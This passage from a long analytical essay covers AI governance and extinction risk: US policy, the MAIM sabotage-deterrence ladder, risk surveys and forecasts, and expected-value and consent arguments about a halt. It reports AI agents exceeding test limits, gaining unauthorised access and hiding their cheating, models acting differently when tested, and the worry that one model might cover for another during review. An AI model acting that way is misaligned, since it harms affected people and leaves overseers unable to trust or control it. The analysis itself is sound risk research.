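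However, if the argument's premises are true, they support prohibition, because a halt keeps the climber near the ground. They count instead against the alignment research that Amodei and others rely on. They would count against a temporary pause only if the pause made people confident enough to resume the climb and go higher than before.

### The American position

President Donald Trump told the UN on September 22, 2026, that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He also promised to be "very careful", though ABC News reports that he continues to call fears about AI a "hoax". Someone who takes the danger more seriously could still defend his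 policy on the grounds that global rules may bind honest countries more than dishonest ones, and that a country with a secure lead can give up some of it for safety.

A week later the administration chose a domestic and voluntary approach, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The accord's defenders can fairly say that it produced deadlines within about two months, whereas a treaty might take years. But the commitments are only pledges, and the outside auditors may have no more power than the embedded evaluators that Karpf criticised.

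Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, responds to the argument from national advantage while accepting that the advantage matters. He argues that the United States leads China by only a few months in AI research but has about nine times as much AI compute, a lead worth several years. It could cap the compute that companies use for research and still use its far larger stock of chips to deploy AI, so it would lose little by slowing research.

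This is a better argument for pacing than for an American halt, because if the United States were overtaken, having many chips running older models might not make up for it. Supporters of binding rules add that a lead doesn't protect against loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, belonged to an American company.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a more systematic alternative called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They reject a moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

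A state considering a project to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to try to stop it. If the project succeeded, the state could dominate them, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would also have the means to stop the project, because large data centres are hard to defend. Building a centre underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. The state would therefore not make the attempt, even without a treaty.

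The threat rises through five levels:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want every state to know this ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would also put data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

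Detection is a serious difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence needs a clear line that rivals can monitor, a credible ability and will to enforce it, and an opponent who weighs the costs as expected. A satellite can spot a huge new data centre, but it can't show whether the AI systems inside are serving customers or designing more advanced AI. Covert sabotage is also a weak deterrent. Training runs often fail on their own, which helps an attacker go unnoticed, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. But a government that blames a bug doesn't learn that its rivals will stop it, so the attack only delays its work.

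A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why early detection matters so much. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose the up-front cost (I) is 1 and the loss from nuclear war (D) is 100. For a first strike to be worthwhile, the prize must exceed about 12 if the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate (π) is 90%, but 910 if that chance is 10%. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make a first strike much less tempting.

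In the model, there is no such protection in a race to AGI. A state that reached AGI first with an aligned system would dominate its rivals so completely that they could not retaliate. A misaligned system would ruin both that state and its rivals, even if the rivals had held back. Sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, so a state that notices too late can no longer threaten it.

Other critics fear escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the mutual slowdown that deterrence could bring, but warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that states have not made their red lines on AI clear and may become unable to identify an attacker with confidence. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, destroying data centres would be a dramatic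 escalation from present relations between the United States and China, and most past sabotage has occurred in wartime. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. That is plausible while cyberattacks work, but states would most need the threat of physical attack against a project that can block them.

Supporters of binding rules can reply that MAIM itself requires substantial agreement between states. Hendrycks and colleagues call for inspections and formal understandings not to fortify data centres. As a precedent for keeping both sides vulnerable, they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which was binding. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will push states towards verification. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also allows attacks, so the two camps disagree less about force than about whether states should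 write the rules before making threats. To avoid sabotage, a state would also have to keep its own companies from crossing a rival's red line, which voluntary commitments like those in the White House Accord cannot guarantee.

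## How likely is catastrophe, and how good is the evidence?

Estimates of the chance that AI will end in disaster run from almost zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from well-known people in the field, including less than 0.01% from LeCun, 10–20% from Hinton, 20% from Bengio, 10–25% from Amodei and more than 95% from Yudkowsky.

Some of them were estimating the chance of extinction, while others included any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The same list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%, so quoting the 46% as an extinction risk more than doubles that figure.

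### What researchers and forecasters estimated

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The survey randomly assigned respondents different wordings of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

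| Cause and period in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so an outcome caused that way can't be more likely than the outcome from all causes combined, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Perhaps the mention of control made respondents imagine a vivid story. People also tend to answer in round numbers, and someone who thinks the risk is "small but real" might write either 5% or 10%.

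About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a more demanding exercise, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about short-term events. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about the risk from AI, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were about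 2% and 12%.

Since then, estimates of when powerful AI will arrive have changed much more than estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In the 2022 round of AI Impacts' survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047, but the median estimate of the risk was still 5%.

Newer surveys mostly cover questions other than the likelihood of catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AI to have effects by 2040 comparable to those of a "technology of the century". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour this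 whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, so the result is better evidence of support for a slowdown than of the size of the risk.

Some insiders have become more alarmed about the near future. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that those building the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Christiano then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). These people know the technology well, but less worried colleagues had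 little reason to post about it that week.

Many Americans are worried too. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) cites five polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Politicians have reason to care about these figures, but few respondents have any special knowledge of the risk.

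### How good past forecasts were

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about the pace of AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

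AI has advanced in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

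In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own aggressive scenario, in which AI advances to superintelligence during 2027. By their measures, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on one software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. On this record, most forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, though the boldest somewhat overestimated it.

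Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but this is weak evidence that they also underestimate the risk of extinction. That risk is the chance that someone builds a dangerous system multiplied by the chance that the system then kills everyone. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to the first and 1% to the second. Her estimate of extinction is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If she becomes certain that the system will be built, her estimate rises only to 1%. To reach 10%, she would have to change her mind about what the system would do, and a mathematics score is poor evidence about that.

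The two chances are connected, though. A forecaster who trusted alignment researchers to solve the problem by 2060 should be less confident if the researchers have only until 2028. But faster progress might help the researchers if AI can do some of their work.

A forecaster can also misjudge what AI will be able to do but still be right about its effects. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This supports the view that AI is a normal technology, but slow economic change would not make us much safer if a single escaped system could do great harm.

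*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so the results do not show which group to trust. The experts were less wrong about AI. They gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while superforecasters gave 2.3%.

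### What AI systems have done

Observing AI systems may reduce the need to rely on opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest review of evidence from such observations, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union named representatives to its advisory panel. It concluded that AI systems were getting better at working autonomously but did not yet have the abilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control. It also described models that distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. Good behaviour in a test is therefore less reassuring.

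Several of the most relevant incidents came after that review. The best known is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating. According to Hendrix, agents run by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on outside systems in 2026.

Anthropic's own cases show how much the circumstances matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the test to the open internet, so Claude was roughly following instructions when it attacked what looked like the target. The case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August is harder to excuse. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and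 Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%. Anthropic's first search of its own records found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly 0.002%. Neither figure is a general rate of AI misbehavior, because the tests differed in what they allowed and what they asked the model to do. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four it already knew about. That is somewhat reassuring, but the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by its first filter, which would be a weakness if one model ever covered up for another.

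Incidents like these show that capable agents sometimes pursue a task past limits that people have set, and occasionally conceal it, which is the mechanism behind the fear of misaligned AI. To cause extinction, a system that behaved this way would also have to resist every attempt to shut it down, gain enormous power in the physical world and survive without human help. No incident so far has tested whether a system could do those things.

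How far an incident should move an estimate of catastrophe depends on how likely it would be in a world that avoids catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and thinks such incidents would have a 95% chance of happening if the world were heading for one. If they would also happen in 60% of safe worlds, because people always secure new software badly at first, the estimate rises only to about 8%. If they would happen in just 10% of safe worlds, it rises to 33%. The mistakes in Anthropic's tests are closer to the 60% case, since careless testers exist in safe worlds too. The concealment in the Hugging Face case is more worrying, because a careless set-up doesn't explain it.

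### Low risk because of limited ability

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has examined Anthropic's claims about risk in detail. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

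In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the rating was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

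If the main reason to think today's models are safe is their limited ability, each more capable model weakens the case for their safety, and faster progress weakens it sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

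Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. And AI improves most easily at "well-specified tasks", so a doubling there doesn't mean that models are getting better at everything twice as fast, or becoming dangerous twice as fast.

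METR has been less confident than Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The judgement that risk was low covers particular models over a few months, so it is compatible with a much higher estimate for later systems.

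### Objections to the estimates

Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of the probability of extinction have no reliable basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but nobody has a record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Those who give estimates reply that governments also have to judge the chance of nuclear war without a useful base rate. Engineers can estimate the risk of an unprecedented accident from the failure rates of the parts, but nobody knows those rates for superintelligence. The sceptics are right that the estimates can't be precise. But their objection also applies to LeCun's estimate of 0.01%, so they can't use it to show that the risk is tiny.

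Another objection is that the people who answer these surveys are unusual. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the talks began. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, and their median was between 40% and 60%, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. People who attend an event on existential risk are hardly typical, though the two groups also answered at different times and chose from different sets of answers.

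The AI Impacts survey has a milder version of the problem, because roughly 85% of the researchers contacted did not respond. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. If everyone who didn't respond thought the chance negligible, the share among all the researchers contacted would be only about 6–8%. That is an extreme assumption, and most respondents were hopeful, so it is unlikely that only frightened researchers replied. But with so few responses, the results could still be substantially biased.

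*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned tended to be the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the thesis that almost any goal favours certain subgoals. The survey can't show whether knowing more about AI safety might improve people's estimates or whether people who already worry are more likely to learn about it. Prohibitionists can say that the least concerned experts are calm because they haven't met the argument, but people who find an argument silly don't usually go on to study its vocabulary.

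The most damaging objection is that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. The questions sound nearly the same, but the forecasts reached even odds in 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates alongside its tournament. Their median estimate of extinction risk fell from a few per cent to less than one in ten million when the institute gave them examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

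Defenders can reply that ordinary people are bad at small probabilities, and that different wordings changed the researchers' median estimate of the risk only from 5% to 10%. They can add that the tournament's experts had months to think and rewards for accuracy, and still put the risk at 3%. But the superforecasters had the same time and rewards and put it at 0.38%. The surveys are decent evidence that many informed people, including many who are hopeful about AI, think the risk is more than negligible. They are weak evidence for any particular number, so they can't justify a policy that makes sense at 5% but not at 1%.

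### What should change the estimate

Extinction can happen only once, so we can never confirm a 5% risk of it through repeated trials, as we can confirm the risk of driving from crash records. Some observations should still change a reasonable person's estimate substantially.

Evaluators currently consider new models safe mainly because the models' abilities are limited. Estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe should fall considerably if evaluators with full access to a far more capable model could show that its goals made it safe, using tests it could not recognise as tests. Estimates should rise, even without an accident, if evaluators reported that limited ability no longer offered protection and that they had found nothing to replace it.

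Incidents will be more informative when developers report them consistently. If models took unauthorised actions less often in comparable tests as they became more capable, that would be evidence that alignment methods were keeping up. An agent that resisted being switched off during ordinary use, or kept hiding its actions after developers trained it not to, would be much more worrying than another badly configured test. The time people have to correct mistakes also depends on the pace of research. They would have longer if the acceleration that METR measured faded because AI could not choose good research questions, and less time if it continued while methods for checking models did not improve.

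It would also help to rerun the 2022 tournament and ask how likely superintelligence would be to cause human extinction if someone built it by 2030. If superforecasters now accepted the faster pace but still answered well below 1%, that would show their low estimates had never depended on slow progress. If their answers rose towards those of the AI experts, that would show much of the earlier disagreement was about how soon superintelligence would arrive.

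## How much risk is enough to justify a halt?

Two people who agree that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone can still disagree about whether to stop building it. One might add up expected deaths, while the other thinks no company has the right to risk strangers' lives. Better forecasts alone won't settle that disagreement, so they also need to compare their principles.

### Counting only people now alive

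Under the principle of expected value, people should weigh each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best total. For people alive today, this means comparing the deaths a halt would cause by delaying AI's medical benefits with the deaths it would prevent by making extinction less likely.

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a share *f* of those deaths and a halt would delay it by *T* years. The halt then costs 60 million × *f* × *T* lives. It breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by

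(60 million × *f* × *T*) ÷ 8.2 billion

If AI would prevent 30% of deaths, a ten-year halt costs 180 million lives and breaks even at a cut of about 2.2 percentage points. Other assumptions give very different thresholds, shown here in percentage points:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 1-year halt | 10-year halt | 50-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 11 |
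| 90% | 0.7 | 6.6 | 33 |

The last column is rough because it ignores births and ageing. Nobody knows which row is right. New medicines need trials and factories, so AI might prevent few deaths in its first years even if it later prevented most deaths.

The threshold applies to the reduction in risk, so a high risk does not justify a halt by itself. On this calculation, someone who expects a ten-year halt to lower the risk from 6% to 3% has a reason to want one, while someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks ten years of research would leave it there does not. Any risk the halt creates must also be subtracted from the reduction.

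It may be better to count years of life than lives, since most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If AI would give each person it saved 15 more years, while each victim of extinction would lose 40, the threshold for the ten-year halt falls from 2.2 points to about 0.8. If AI could reverse ageing, however, an 80-year-old who died just before the cure would lose as many centuries of life as a child would. AI might then prevent 90% of deaths, which would raise the threshold to 6.6 points.

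### Surgery or Russian roulette?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make existential risk an academic subject, takes seriously the prospect that superintelligence could cure ageing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

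His first model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People have 40 years left on average without it. He assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old with it, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

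The 97% figure compares launching with never launching, whereas most proposals for a prohibition include conditions for ending it. On these assumptions, launching at a 90% risk would be better than never launching, but it would still be absurd if 20 years of research could reduce the risk to 10%.

Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

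Here *p* is the risk of extinction if the launch happens today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at about 0.07%. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
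|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk falls slowly, waiting is pointless unless the risk is very high, and a long wait is unnecessary if it falls quickly. The formula allows a launch even when the risk is still substantial. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, people would wait more than nine years and then launch with a risk of about 19%.

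These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom gets an annual death rate of 2.5% by dividing 1 by the 40 years people have left, as if they were equally likely to die at every age. But 170,000 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people is less than 0.8% a year, because most people are far from old age. With that rate in the formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the present population would age in the meantime. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are mostly modest therefore rests partly on a death rate that is more than three times too high for the first years of waiting.

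In a more elaborate model, he assumes that safety work would go fastest once there was a complete system to study. He therefore favours building one quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Prohibitionists would stop much earlier, because a system that powerful might escape during testing.

Self-interest would also lead people to disagree about when to launch. The old and the sick have the most to lose from a delay, while young and comfortable people can wait for a safer launch. Bostrom argues that a government giving extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner.

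Bostrom leaves future generations out of all these models. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complex view.

### Growth against survival

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction that would be worth. He finds that the answer depends mostly on how quickly extra income stops improving people's lives, which he represents with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however high income gets.

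In one version of the model, society makes a single choice about an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone as soon as people switched it on. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | AI brings growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, even infinite income raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because people who are already well off gain little from more money and would be risking everything they have. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so a person can rationally trade one for the other.

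In Jones's model, society must either adopt the AI or refuse it for good, so his figures, like Bostrom's 97%, are of little use in judging a temporary halt. He acknowledges that waiting while safety improves may be best. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to the model, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some pause was best in certain cases.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) helps to estimate how much a halt would be worth. It starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies will spend to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. Jones concludes that, in most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given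 no weight.

The same figures apply to a halt. If a halt cost everyone 5% of their income for ten years, each person would lose half a year's income, and cutting the risk by little more than 0.4 percentage points would justify that. Lost income is therefore a fairly weak objection to a halt, at least in a rich country, and lost cures are a much better one.

### Why extinction would be bad

The calculations so far count extinction as 8.2 billion deaths and nothing more. Some philosophers accept this because they think extinction is bad only for the suffering and early deaths it involves. On their view, nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity died out. They would still regard an AI that killed everyone as the worst possible catastrophe, since no other could have so many victims. People might also suffer in ways that victims of smaller disasters do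 not if they knew that everyone they loved was about to die and everything they had worked for was about to be lost.

Others think the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the deaths themselves. Derek Parfit argued that a war that kills everybody would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of people, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Some philosophers would add the loss of art and science, or of projects that take many generations to finish.

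A few people think a world without humans would be better than this one. David Benatar, the best known of them, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. But he and most of the others want people to voluntarily stop having children, and they condemn killing.

Nearly everyone in this debate therefore agrees that an AI should not kill humanity, but they disagree about how much harm to accept to prevent it. For the first group, the ten-year halt must still cut the risk of extinction by about 2.2 percentage points to be justified. For Benatar's group, the threshold should be higher, because the empty world afterwards would offset some of the harm of extinction. For Parfit's group, it may be close to zero. Bostrom once estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If extinction would prevent that many lives, a halt that led to 180 million deaths would be worthwhile even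 if it cut the risk by only one part in 56 million.

People can also mean different things by "humanity". Bostrom has used the word for any intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI. Someone who accepts that definition, and thinks AI systems could have good lives, may regard AI replacing humans as a terrible crime against the people alive at the time but not as the end of humanity's future.

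David Thorstad, another philosopher, thinks that arguments from future generations greatly exaggerate the value of reducing extinction risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that people today can mainly affect the risk in their own century. Those 10¹⁶ lives depend on humanity surviving ten million more centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, yet many people who make these arguments put this century's risk at 15–20%.

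A companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, argues that the more dangerous people expect the world to remain, the less future they can save by preventing one disaster. If the risk in every century is *r*, humanity can expect to survive for another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. That is only four centuries if *r* is 20%, but almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

The break-even point depends heavily on the level of risk in later centuries. Suppose 10 billion people would live in each future century. To break even, a ten-year halt that led to 180 million deaths would have to cut the risk by about 0.37 percentage points if the later risk is 20% per century, but by only 0.002 points if it is 0.1%.

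People who expect a vast future usually reply that the present is a "time of perils", after which the danger will fall to a low level. *High risk, low reward* questions this assumption. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. That reply is quite strong, because an average over uncertain futures depends mostly on the longest ones. Even a 1% chance of 10¹⁶ future lives is an expected 10¹⁴ lives, which puts the threshold at about two in a million.

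An aligned superintelligence might end the time of perils by helping people prevent wars and pandemics. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future therefore has good reason to fear a permanent halt, but also good reason to accept a long one, since a few decades matter little compared with a million years. Thorstad's criticism does not affect the calculation for people now alive, because that calculation does not depend on future generations.

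### Who may impose the risk

Adding up lives leaves out who takes the gamble and who is harmed if it fails. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, but Häggström notes that AI companies have asked almost none of the people whose lives they may be risking.

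The first nuclear test is a precedent. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the possibility and found it very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test in July 1945 without asking anybody else.

Nobody could live by a rule against imposing any risk without consent. Drivers put pedestrians in some danger on every trip, and if each person on Earth had a veto, nobody could build a dam or an airport. A workable rule therefore needs a level of risk below which consent is unnecessary, or some way for people to consent collectively.

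Regulators have set such limits for other technologies. British safety regulators say an industrial activity may expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation, although core damage need not kill anyone. Aviation authorities want no more than about one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years would expose every person to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit. Meeting that limit would require a risk of extinction of no more than 0.1% over the decade.

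The comparison is imperfect because engineers can test reactors and aircraft in ways that nobody can test a superintelligence, and because a superintelligence might bring benefits that a new airliner can't, such as a cure for cancer. Patients sometimes accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation for the sake of a cure. But Bostrom's analogy with surgery is weakest on consent, since patients choose the operation themselves. A surgeon who operated on people without asking them would do wrong even if the operation raised their life expectancy.

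In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for not discussing consent. He thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand-year life, though nobody seems to have asked people about that exact trade-off.

Some writers prefer to let each person set a limit. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Decision-makers may also be willing to take too much risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple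 model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who cared about their own survival should accept even more.

A majority vote would not settle everything, because healthy voters could refuse a launch that dying people wanted, and a majority in favour would still endanger those who voted no. Defenders of a halt can answer that killing someone is worse than failing to provide a cure, so the people who would die in an AI disaster have a stronger complaint than those who would die waiting for a cure. Most people accept some distinction like this in everyday life. Someone who rejects it will count both kinds of death equally and return to the break-even calculation.

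### Weak and strong precaution

Both the calculations and the regulators' limits need a probability, but Vold and Harris observe that nobody can verify one for an unprecedented event. Precaution appeals to many people for this reason. As a moral principle, it has two quite different versions.

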